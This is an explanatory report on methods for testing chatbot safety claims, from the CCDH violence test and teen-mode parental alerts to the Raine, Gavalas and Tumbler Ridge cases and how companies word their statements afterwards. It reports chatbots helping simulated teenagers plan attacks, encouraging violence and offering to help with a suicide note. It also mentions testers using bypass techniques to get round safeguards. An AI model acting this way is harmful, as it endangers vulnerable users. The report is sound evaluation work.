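Most tests start with a persona, the person the tester pretends to be, and an account to match. The account's age and history can change the result. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, covers a mode for which OpenAI promised to notify parents about dangerous chats. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Testers who used only one kind of account could have missed either that the alerts sometimes work or that they sometimes fail. OpenAI's promise is one of the few process claims that outsiders can check, because the parent receives the alert.

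Many researchers send their messages through an API, the channel software developers use to reach a model, instead of through an account on the company's app. This lets them run thousands of conversations cheaply, but it usually leaves out the app's system instructions and some of its filters. Because these tests cover the model without the full app, they are weaker evidence about a claim that names ChatGPT or the Gemini app.

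A scenario sets out what the persona wants and how much to reveal. Each scenario should also have a harmless version, because otherwise a chatbot that refused every question about schools would get a perfect score on a test about school shootings. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses a similar comparison to study the effect of delusional beliefs. Its 30 simulated users follow the same instructions about rising distress, with and without extra instructions to voice a delusional belief, so a consistent difference in the replies probably comes from the delusion.

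The number of turns in a test matters because safeguards can weaken as a chat goes on. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots often gave appropriate, scripted replies in brief exchanges about mental health but did much worse in longer ones. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used 20 turns because most conversations in its pilot tests had converged by about turn 15. Conversations with simulated users may converge that early, but 20 turns would cover only a small part of the day on which Jonathan Gavalas reportedly exchanged more than 1,000 messages with Gemini.

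Replies vary by chance, so testers need to run each scenario several times. In large tests, another language model usually grades the replies. People should grade a sample too, and the testers should publish how often the human and model grades agree.

Testers should write down what counts as a failure before the first conversation, so that they can't change the standard after seeing the replies. The Youth AI Safety Institute uses a pass mark of 95% for five severe harms, and ChatGPT's teen mode fell short on three of them. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a test of how models respond to growing delusions, separately scores whether the model confirms the delusion, whether it enables harm, and whether it offers a safety intervention.

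### Ten chatbots and 720 replies

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, published the results of a test it had run with CNN on ten chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys. The tests took place between November 5 and December 11, 2025, according to MEXC's *Popular chatbots become ‘willing accomplices’ in violent attacks* (2026), a reprint of an article from the news site Rappler. The 18 scenarios, nine set in the United States and nine in Ireland, included school attacks, assassinations and bombings.

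Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes a formula of four prompts. Two suggested that the user was thinking about violence, for instance by asking how to make bullies regret what they had done and then about famous school shooters. The other two asked for help, one with a location and one with a weapon. The testers ran each of the 18 scenarios twice and scored two replies per run, for a total of 72 scored replies from each chatbot.

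A reply counted as assistance if it gave actionable information, such as which weapon to use, where to buy one or which location to target. It counted as "not actionable" if the chatbot tried to help but gave information that was irrelevant or had no practical detail. A refusal had to be explicit and contain nothing potentially useful. Across all ten chatbots, about 75% of replies counted as assistance and 12% discouraged violence.

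| Chatbot | Assisted | Refused | Discouraged or encouraged violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 0% | Did not reliably discourage |
| Meta AI | 97% | At most 3% | Did not reliably discourage |
| Gemini, Copilot, Replika | More than half | Less than half | Did not reliably discourage |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek | More than half | Less than half | Occasionally discouraged |
| Character.AI | More than half | Less than half | Encouraged in seven cases |
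| Snapchat's My AI | At most 46% | 54% | Short refusals, no discouragement |
| Claude | At most 32% | 68.1% | Discouraged in 76% of replies |

Claude accounts for most of the discouragement. The ten chatbots discouraged violence in 12% of their 720 replies, or about 86. About 55 of these were among Claude's 72 replies, which leaves about 31 of 648, or 5%, for the other nine chatbots. Because the test could give a reply more than one code, it also shows that Claude discouraged violence more often than it refused, so at least six of its replies argued against violence without being refusals.

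The seven Character.AI cases are harder to turn into a rate. Hart's *Chatbots encouraged ‘teens’ to plan shootings in study* reports that the chatbot also helped to plan an attack in six of them. But at least two of the published lines, about bullies and about a health insurance executive, seem to answer the scene-setting prompts rather than the scored requests. If so, dividing seven by 72 would be wrong. It is safer to say that Character.AI urged violence several times in 36 short conversations, which is enough to refute any claim that it never does.

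Character.AI was the only chatbot that CCDH found explicitly encouraging violence, so the test gives no evidence against Google's statement that Gemini is "designed to not encourage real-world violence". But Google's guidelines for the Gemini app also rule out enabling dangerous activities. Gemini gave advice about weapons to users who had been discussing attacks, which would break those guidelines if their wording was the same in late 2025.

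OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025, which was in force during the test, forbids actionable help for a user who has shown harmful intent. ChatGPT gave maps of a high school campus to a user interested in school violence. Whether that broke the rule depends on how clearly the earlier messages revealed a plan. A boy who asks about bullies and then about famous killers has given a strong hint, but he hasn't said that he intends to hurt anyone. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT should answer some such users and talk to them about the bullying. An answer that supplies the map and ignores the earlier messages would be harder to defend.

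### What 72 replies can establish

Claude refused in 49 of 72 cases. If the testers had repeated the exercise, chance alone would have produced a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would include the true rate in 95% of many repeated tests. Here the interval is roughly 57% to 78%.

That calculation treats the 72 replies as independent, but four come from each scenario. If Claude recognised the danger in one run of a scenario, it probably did in the other. The usual correction divides the number of replies by

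*1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

where *m* is the number of replies per scenario, and *ρ* is how alike those replies tend to be, from 0 (no more alike than replies from different scenarios) to 1 (always the same). With *m* = 4 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 72 replies contain about as much information as 29 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 50% to 82%. If the four replies always matched, there would in effect be only 18, and the interval would be 45% to 85%. Calculating the real *ρ* would require the scores for each scenario.

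Some of the rankings are therefore uncertain. Even before the correction, My AI's 54% refusal rate has an interval of 43% to 65%, which overlaps with Claude's, so another test could put My AI ahead. Perplexity assisted in just two more replies than Meta AI. The gap between those two and Claude is far too large to be chance, as is the gap between Claude and the other chatbots on discouraging violence.

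Chatbots that never failed need a different calculation, which statisticians call the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. Suppose a chatbot encourages violence in a share *p* of conversations. The chance of seeing no such failure in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

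Nine of the chatbots didn't explicitly encourage violence in any of the 36 conversations each had. By the rule of three, each could still do so in up to one in twelve such conversations. So the test provides almost no evidence that they rarely encourage violence, though it provides good evidence that most of them often assist.

To support a claim that its chatbot fails in at most one in 10,000 conversations, a company would need about 30,000 test conversations with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure. The conversations would also have to differ, because sending the same message 30,000 times only tests the reply to that message. Automated tests are approaching this size. The largest one described below included 32,555 conversations, but these were spread across 18 chatbots, or about 1,800 each. A chatbot with no failures in 1,800 conversations would have shown a failure rate below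 roughly one in 600.

### The companies' replies

OpenAI called the test "flawed and misleading". The test's broad definition of assistance is a weakness that would support part of this complaint. An address or the name of a shop counts, even if anyone could find it with a search engine. The 75% figure would also mislead readers who took it as the share of all dangerous conversations in which chatbots help, because CCDH wrote the scenarios and nobody knows how common such conversations are. But the complaint doesn't show that the individual replies were acceptable. OpenAI could check all 72 of ChatGPT's scored replies against the Model Spec's definition of forbidden help, have two outside coders do the same, and publish how many were violations.

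OpenAI and Google also said they had introduced new models since the test. That doesn't change how the older models behaved, and new models aren't always safer. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, some of ChatGPT's protections got worse after the teen mode launched in August 2026. The testers sent the same prompts from the same kinds of accounts in July and early August, which makes this a better comparison than most. However, OpenAI also updated its GPT-5.6 model in August, so the teen mode may not be the cause. Testing adult accounts in both periods would have helped separate the effects of the two changes.

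CCDH appears to have tested ChatGPT again, on other subjects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a November test with simulated children, in which harmful replies rose from 41% to 82% when testers used simple bypass techniques. The article calls the group the "Center for Countering Digital Harm", but credits it with CCDH's earlier *Fake Friend* research. In that 2025 research, 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) were harmful, according to Altiorem's *Fake friend*. The fall from 53% to 41% would be evidence of progress only if both tests used similar prompts, the same definition of harm and the same way of accessing the model.

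Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the violence test on current models. The closest substitute is a different test from May 2026. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office got popular chatbots to produce attack plans in less than half a day. The investigators were trying to get round the safeguards, so their results show what a determined person could obtain, but not how the chatbots answer a teenager who asks directly.

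A rerun would be cheap, and 72 replies per chatbot would be enough to detect a large improvement, such as a fall in assistance from 75% to 50%. It should mix the original scenarios with new ones that the companies haven't seen, because a chatbot might otherwise pass only because its developer had trained it on the published prompts. Companies know how to do this kind of testing. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta's contractors used fake teen accounts to test three rival chatbots.

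Meta told CNN that it had fixed the problem but didn't say how, and Microsoft said that new safety features had improved Copilot's responses. Both statements could be true, but they leave unclear whether the changes cover the general pattern of a user revealing an interest in violence and then asking for something ordinary, or only the requests that CNN showed the companies. Testing the chatbots with new scenarios would also settle that question.

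Character.AI pointed to its "prominent disclaimers" and said that conversations with its characters are fictional. A disclaimer may keep a user from mistaking a character for a person, but any real information the character gives is still just as usable. In one scenario, the chatbot gave the address of a political party's headquarters and asked whether the user was planning a raid.

CCDH also speculated that Claude might no longer do so well, because Anthropic had since rolled back a longstanding safety pledge. That change is a reason to retest Claude, but it isn't evidence of how Claude now responds.

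### Simulated users and longer conversations

Four prompts are too few to show how a chatbot behaves once a user resists its advice. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues tested this behavior in 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). Each conversation began with one of 15 scripted messages disclosing suicidal thoughts, at three levels of severity. Each time the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user declined, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. The researchers ran every opening message ten times on every chatbot, for 2,550 conversations.

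In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot's first reply recommended outside help, which is the part a short test would have measured. In the rest, a later reply did. Each chatbot recommended outside help in all 150 of its conversations, so by the rule of three, the chance that it never does so is below about 2% for messages like these.

The chatbots differed widely in how they responded after the first refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. The researchers tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version gave up sooner in all five pairs. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence fell by about half. This is direct evidence that a newer model isn't necessarily safer, at least for this behaviour.

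It's less clear that dropping the referral sooner is worse. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral after a refusal, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral, but once the subject had changed, it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of replies. Someone who has declined a hotline five times may not benefit from being given the number again. Asking why they don't want to call seems more promising, but only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked this. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how a chatbot should respond to a refusal. They tested the chatbots without system instructions, so the companies' own apps might behave differently.

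A script can't adapt to the chatbot's replies. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, used a language model to play teenagers aged 13 to 17, following scenarios that clinicians wrote. The conversations lasted up to 20 exchanges. When the chatbot set a limit or suggested outside help, the program copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager, such as accepting the limit or pushing back. The copies were identical up to that point, so later differences could be traced to the teenager's response or to chance.

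The 18 chatbots were judged against 22 safety criteria and failed 43.3% of those that applied. A system instruction that gave the user's age and told the model to focus on safety cut the rate to 24.9%. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the failure rate stayed at 52% for indirect signs of suicide risk and close to 75% for responding properly to self-harm. Without the instruction, failures on limits about mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when users pushed back.

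One study found a referral in almost every conversation and the other found that chatbots mostly mishandle self-harm, but these results don't contradict each other because the studies defined failure differently. Nepal and colleagues counted any recommendation to contact a person or service as a referral. Mock and colleagues also wanted chatbots to notice indirect signs, ask suitable follow-up questions and help the teenager find someone to turn to. A company could accurately quote the first result and a critic the second. The definition to use is the one closest to the developer's claim. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "surfaces localized crisis resources" calls for a definition like Nepal's, while a promise of extra care with teenagers needs something closer to the *SAFE-Teen* criteria.

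Simulated users may also not behave like real ones. Clinicians rated the simulator in *SAFE-Teen* "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Real conversations offer a rough check. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases after users disclosed suicidal or self-harming thoughts. Only 69 messages contained such disclosures, so the confidence interval is wide, from about 5% to 19%. These conversations had also gone wrong in other ways, which is hard to imitate in a 20-exchange simulation.

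Researchers have tested chatbots on self-harm much more than on violence towards others. A recent exception is the Christchurch Call Foundation's Elevate benchmark, which tested 11 chatbots on radicalisation. Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, calls this a risk that almost nobody else is measuring.

### Turning an incident into a test

If a full log exists, the most direct test is a replay. The tester sends the model the whole conversation before the disputed reply, collects 100 answers, and classifies each one. If 30 of them encourage self-harm, the original reply was not a rare event. The tester can then remove one element at a time, such as the role-play or the stored memories, to see which ones affect how often the model gives such answers.

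A replay on a newer model is biased because the earlier replies in the log came from the old model. The newer model might have steered the conversation elsewhere by message 20 and never reached the dangerous point. But a tester who starts over with the newer model may not reach that point either. Running both tests would show whether the newer model avoids the situation, handles it better, or neither.

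Most incident reports include only a few quotations, so researchers have to generalise from the reported pattern. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started with 18 reported cases, three for each of six harms, including suicide, homicide and psychosis. They summarised each case as what the chatbot did and what followed. A language model then wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, making 2,160 scenarios. The simulated user's messages grew more alarming in stages based on clinical theories.

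The team sent these messages to four models and had another model label each reply as improving the situation, worsening it or neither. On average, 86.7% of GPT-5's replies improved the situation, compared with 25.8% for Euryale, a model that hobbyists adapted for role-play. In the homicide scenarios, 77.4% of Euryale's replies made things worse, as did 60.9% of those from Gemma 3, Google's small open model. Even GPT-5 did worse with early warning signs (76.4% improved) than with the fourth stage of a crisis (93.0%), although an early reply has more chance of changing what happens.

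These figures are better for finding weak spots than for judging a company's claim. GPT-5 summarised the cases and wrote the user's messages, and the smaller GPT-5-mini graded the replies, so the test may have favoured GPT-5. The grader also saw a description of each scenario, including the expected harmful outcome, but not the earlier messages. Someone coding a real transcript should see the earlier messages and not the description. Because the user's messages were written in advance, the simulated user got worse however good the replies were. The label "worsens" covers failing to notice an escalation as well as encouraging one, so it is much broader than the behaviour that Google and OpenAI say their chatbots avoid.

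Reporters usually run a simpler test by opening the app and seeing whether it misbehaves. Oberoi (2026) tried in October to reproduce behaviour described in Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, but couldn't (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). The alleged conversations took place in 2025, and Oberoi notes that Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for responding to self-harm and crises.

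His result is what one would expect if the safeguards now work, but also if the allegations were false, if the failure depends on a particular character or a long history, or if the failure is uncommon. By the rule of three, even 50 attempts without a failure would only put the failure rate below about 6%. These tests would not reveal much about 2025 anyway, because the product has changed.

A single bad reply in October 2026 would have been more informative, because it would have shown that the new safeguards can still fail, but it wouldn't have proved that the conversations in the lawsuit took place. To test the allegations, someone would have to run the 2025 characters on the 2025 model, and only Character.AI could supply both, if it has kept them.

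## How companies describe incidents afterwards

When outsiders can't establish what happened in an old conversation, readers often rely on the account of the company that holds the log. These accounts are usually a few sentences long and vary little between cases. They combine factual claims, which a record could confirm or refute, with statements of feeling, intention or legal position, which no transcript could contradict.

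### Two theories of crisis statements

Image repair theory, which the communication scholar William Benoit developed in the 1990s, classifies such statements. It treats an accusation as two claims, that something bad happened and that the accused is responsible for it, and lists five strategies for answering. A company can deny the accusation or shift the blame. It can evade responsibility, for instance by pleading an accident or good intentions. It can make the act seem less offensive, which includes praising its own record ("bolstering") and attacking the accuser. It can promise corrective action. Finally, it can admit fault and ask for forgiveness, which Benoit calls "mortification".

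Under Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory, the right response to a crisis depends on how much responsibility people attribute to the organisation. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), one of the few studies to apply the theory to AI, summarises the responses in three groups: deny, diminish (excuses and justifications) and rebuild (apology and compensation). OpenAI's conduct fits the theory fairly well. It apologised over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, where by its own account it had banned the shooter but not told the police, and denied responsibility for the death of Adam Raine, where the cause is in dispute.

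Neither theory distinguishes true statements from false ones, so an honest denial and a lie fall into the same category. Popchanovska and colleagues treat denial as "friction" that delays correction, which is fair only when the accusation is right. A checker can use the categories to identify how a statement serves the company, but still needs a record to test whether the statement is true.

### Google's statement on Gavalas

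Google begins its statement on the Gavalas suit with its "deepest sympathies" to the family. It admits nothing, so this isn't mortification in Benoit's sense. Google then says it is reviewing the claims but doesn't promise to publish what it finds.

In the next sentence, which sounds the most like a concession, Google says its models "generally perform well" in such conversations, "but unfortunately AI models are not perfect". Google is talking about AI models in general, and it never says that Gemini failed Gavalas. In Benoit's terms, the first half of the sentence is bolstering and the second is close to a plea of accident. In the sentence about Gemini's design, Google pleads good intentions.

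The transcripts that journalists read partly support Google's one specific claim, about the hotline referrals. Google doesn't mention what Gemini wrote between the referrals, the flags the lawyers allege, or whether any employee read the chat.

The role-play explanation, which a spokesperson gave to reporters, isn't in the written statement. It may well correctly explain how the replies came about, but it excuses them only if Gavalas knew the story was fiction. The full log could help show whether he did. A checker would look for messages in which he reported doing something in the real world, such as driving to a place Gemini had named, and then read Gemini's next reply. If Gemini carried on with the mission, role-play would explain how the conversation began but wouldn't excuse continuing it. Google's explanation would be much stronger if he treated the trip as a game.

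Character.AI also argues that its chats are fiction, but it relies on its disclaimers, which it cited in reply to the CCDH test. This defense could be checked against the screens a user saw on the day and any replies in which a character claimed to be a real person, since a disclaimer does little if the character keeps contradicting it.

In court, Character.AI has relied on other arguments. In a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who died, it filed a motion, quoted in slides from George Mason University, arguing that the First Amendment barred the claims and that product liability law doesn't apply to a service. Chat logs couldn't refute either argument, because neither is about what the chatbot wrote. Character.AI and Google settled five suits in January 2026 without admitting fault, so no jury weighed the disclaimers in those cases.

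### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in southern California, started using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Tuquero (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes excerpts from the court records in which ChatGPT gave Raine information about suicide methods, told him he didn't owe his parents his survival and offered to help write a note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so that someone would stop him, ChatGPT advised against it.

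Fortune (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm.

The case has moved slowly since. On February 3, 2026, a California judge joined it with eleven other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI had supported the move and Adam's father had opposed it. In July, Swift reported that the litigation could last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or,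 as OpenAI argues, a service.

### Two accounts on one day

On November 25, 2025, OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in court and published a statement. The two differ a good deal in tone.

In court, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but wrote that a full reading of his chats shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI supported this by claiming that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

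The transcripts can confirm or refute both claims, but they can't establish the conclusion, because a chat log doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot. An earlier history of suicidal thoughts matters to causation. It is a much weaker defence of ChatGPT's replies, since the safeguards are meant for people with such a history.

The figure of 100 referrals is hard to interpret without knowing how many messages called for one. It would be roughly one referral for every two of Adam's 213 mentions of suicide, or about one for every four of the 377 flagged messages. Neither is a proper rate, because the counts come from opposing sides and a single exchange may have contained several referrals. Someone with the transcripts could check whether the reply to each message that called for a referral contained one, and what else it contained.

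Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports another passage, in which OpenAI cites messages where Adam said he had asked people he trusted for help and been ignored. In Benoit's scheme, this is shifting the blame. The transcripts would show that Adam wrote these messages, but not that the events in them happened. They also seem to contain ChatGPT's advice against leaving a sign for his family.

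OpenAI's bluntest argument was that Adam had broken the rules. If anything caused his death, the company wrote in a passage quoted by Futurism, it was his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Lawyers list many defences partly because they may lose any they leave out, so it would be unfair to read every word as OpenAI's considered view. Even so, "unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own posts, in which the company wrote that it had been training its models not to give self-harm instructions since early 2023.

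OpenAI's terms did prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and the archived text would confirm that. It is less clear whether the terms bound Adam. The law professor Eric Goldman told KQED, in a story about a suit against another AI company, that courts are "inconsistent" on whether such terms bind users and that much depends on how the terms were presented on screen.

The terms of use hardly matter for checking a safety claim. OpenAI says that ChatGPT guides people who express suicidal intent towards help. If asking about suicide breaks the terms and so excuses a bad reply, that claim would never apply to the conversations it describes. According to TechSpot, OpenAI also cited a clause under which users agree not to rely on ChatGPT "as a sole source of truth". That would be a reasonable answer to a complaint about a wrong fact, but the Raines' complaint is about ChatGPT's encouragement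 and help.

The public version, OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), includes none of this. It expresses sympathy and promises care, transparency and respect. It also warns of "difficult facts about Adam's mental health" and says that the complaint included "selective portions of his chats that require more context". By calling the portions "selective", OpenAI seems to concede that the quotations are real, since it would probably have said so if it thought they were invented. The full transcripts would show whether the missing context changes how each quoted reply should be coded. The more than 100 referrals are certainly context, but they don't change the fact that the chatbot offered to help with a note.

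The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's court answer "disturbing" and said the company was trying to find fault with everyone else, PC Gamer reports.

OpenAI attacked an accuser more directly in September 2026. New suits over Tumbler Ridge alleged that officials responsible for its public relations had overruled a safety team that wanted to report the shooter's account. OpenAI disputed this and said that a lawyer suing it was making "false claims", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Coombs counts attacks on an accuser as a kind of denial, whereas Benoit counts them as a way to make the act seem less offensive. The category matters less here than the evidence, because the disputed decision was probably put in writing. Records of the safety team's recommendation, the replies to it and the final decision would show which side is right.

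### The reply to eight states

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coaches users to harm themselves and others. The suits share large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so OpenAI could answer them all at once. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply.

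OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It added that "no system can be perfect" and listed parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. It also called for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". In the quoted passages, OpenAI neither admitted nor denied that ChatGPT coached anybody.

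Anyone with an account can confirm that the listed features exist, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's test of the teen mode showed that this doesn't mean they work. "Industry-leading" is a comparison, so OpenAI could fail the institute's test and still lead the industry if its rivals did worse. Testing the claim would require running the same scenarios on rival products, using accounts for users of the same age.

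The table sorts the main forms of response by Benoit's strategies. Some could reasonably go under a different one.

| Form of response | Strategy | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy (Google, OpenAI) | None, unless it admits fault | None needed, since it asserts no fact |
| "Designed to not encourage" (Google) | Good intentions | Design documents, and decisions to keep or drop features |
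| "Generally perform well", "not perfect" (Google) | Bolstering, accident | Failure rate in a random sample of relevant conversations |
| The conversation was role-play (Google) | Reducing offensiveness | Full log, especially the user's reports of real actions |
| Disclaimers (Character.AI) | Reducing offensiveness | The screens users saw, and replies that contradicted them |
| The user broke the terms (OpenAI) | Shifting blame | Archived terms and sign-up screens |
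| Selective quotations (OpenAI) | Attacking the accuser | Full transcripts |
| "Industry-leading" protections (OpenAI) | Bolstering | The same test on rival products |
| Safeguards have since improved (Google promises this, OpenAI reports it) | Corrective action | The same outside test before and after the change |

### What 9,705 database entries record

Popchanovska and colleagues studied how organisations respond to AI failures in general, using 9,705 entries from three databases: 7,027 from the OECD monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. One news article represented each entry. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted every response the article described and found at least one in 6,902 entries. It then gave each of these records up to five labels. A formatting fault removed nine records, leaving 6,893 with a total of 23,994 labels.

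The team started with a list of 23 kinds of risk control, which other researchers had compiled from published frameworks, and added nine that they found in the news. The expanded list has 32 subcategories in eight categories. The new categories cover restrictions on a system, legal and regulatory action, financial remedies, and "avoidance and denial".

Investigations were the most common response, appearing in 2,250 records, or about a third. Denial appeared in only 288, or about 4%, but companies may deny incidents more often than that. The team acknowledges that silence and delay seldom produce an article. It also counts a legal defence as litigation instead of denial, so OpenAI's court answer to the Raines might not qualify. In addition, the team used the first report linked to each incident. For a lawsuit, that report often appears on the day of filing, whereas OpenAI answered the Raines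 three months after they filed.

The labels don't distinguish changes a company made from changes it only announced, though this is what anyone checking its promises would most like to know. The team leaves this to future work because it would require follow-up reporting, but it draws the distinction by hand in five groups of cases. There, it marks OpenAI's longer-term changes after Adam Raine's death as "announced only".

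A company's promise to fix something can easily be recorded as a fix it has already made. In one part of the paper, the team writes that OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would handle personal questions differently and remind users to take breaks. In a table elsewhere, citing the same database record, the team writes that OpenAI "changed" how ChatGPT answers and "added" the reminders. The software that extracted statements from the articles made similar mistakes. Another model checked 375 extracted statements against the articles and rated 86.7% faithful. Most of the rest had dropped a hedge or the name of whoever made the claim.

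### Following one fix

After the Raine suit, OpenAI announced alerts that would tell parents if ChatGPT detected signs that a teenager might be in distress. The company launched them with its parental controls in September 2025. PolitiFact asked how long OpenAI had been working on the controls and got no answer.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families". It didn't say how many parents had linked an account, how many alerts had gone out or how many of those were justified.

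About a year after the launch, an outside test by the Youth AI Safety Institute confirmed that the alerts exist, but they arrived only for accounts with a history of sensitive conversations. Adam had used ChatGPT for months, so his account would have been more like the ones that triggered alerts, provided his parents had linked it to theirs.

After Adam's death, OpenAI also said it was working on ways to connect users with people they trust, but this took longer. Six months after the suit, the version for adults was still described as coming "soon".

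Altman made a much broader claim in October 2025, writing that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax most restrictions. "Mitigate" can mean anything from slightly reducing the problems to almost eliminating them. OpenAI's own tests showed fewer bad replies that autumn, though nobody outside the company reran them.

A later lawsuit concerns conversations that took place after that announcement. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death after Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, and that it agreed to schedule posts to appear after his death. If the chat log confirms this, the safeguards still failed badly in at least one conversation. They could still have improved overall, because safeguards that fail less often can still fail in some conversations.

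### What companies can and cannot say

Companies have good reasons for saying little. Opposing lawyers can use an admission in a press statement as evidence, and early accounts may be wrong. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment, arguing that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances, and sometimes they do. Chats about suicide are also among the most private records, and they may name relatives and friends who never agreed to appear in a lawsuit.

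OpenAI said it filed Adam's transcripts under seal to protect privacy. In December 2025 it added that his family wanted only part of them to stay sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision. After that, the family's privacy was a weaker reason for withholding the rest.

A company can also give numbers without violating a user's privacy. OpenAI said publicly that ChatGPT had referred Adam to help more than 100 times, which revealed none of his words. It could likewise have reported how many replies broke its own rules, which model produced them, and whether any employee had read the flagged messages. The plaintiffs may still get some of this information. According to the National Law Review, they will seek internal safety evaluations and records of tests in which staff tried to provoke bad replies.

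OpenAI has been more candid about its users as a whole. Alongside its estimate for suicidal conversations, it disclosed in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which Tuquero calculated as about 560,000 people. The press repeats such figures, even when covering other companies. Enterprise AI World's article on the suit against Google quotes OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people a week show suicidal intent, but gives no equivalent for Gemini.

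## Audits with access to company records

Publishing every message between a user and a chatbot would still leave some disputes about the company's conduct unsettled. Lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting allege that OpenAI officials overruled staff who wanted to report the shooter's ChatGPT account to the police, which OpenAI disputes. Staff made that decision in internal messages and review notes. An inside audit, which is an independent examination using company records such as logs, flags and reviewers' decisions, could show who is right.

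### One flag and no referral

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Eleven days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her account the previous June without referring her to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers had considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral.

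Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system that looks for banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

The letter doesn't mention disagreement among staff. *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings* (Osman, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police. In its lawsuit, British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leadership refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

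| Point | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A system flagged the first account and staff reviewed it | OpenAI | Admitted |
| OpenAI banned the account and didn't tell the police | OpenAI | Admitted |
| The shooter opened a second account | OpenAI | Admitted |
| Employees discussed telling the police | Wall Street Journal, cited by Osman | Reported |
| Reviewers recommended a referral and leaders refused | British Columbia's lawsuit | Alleged |
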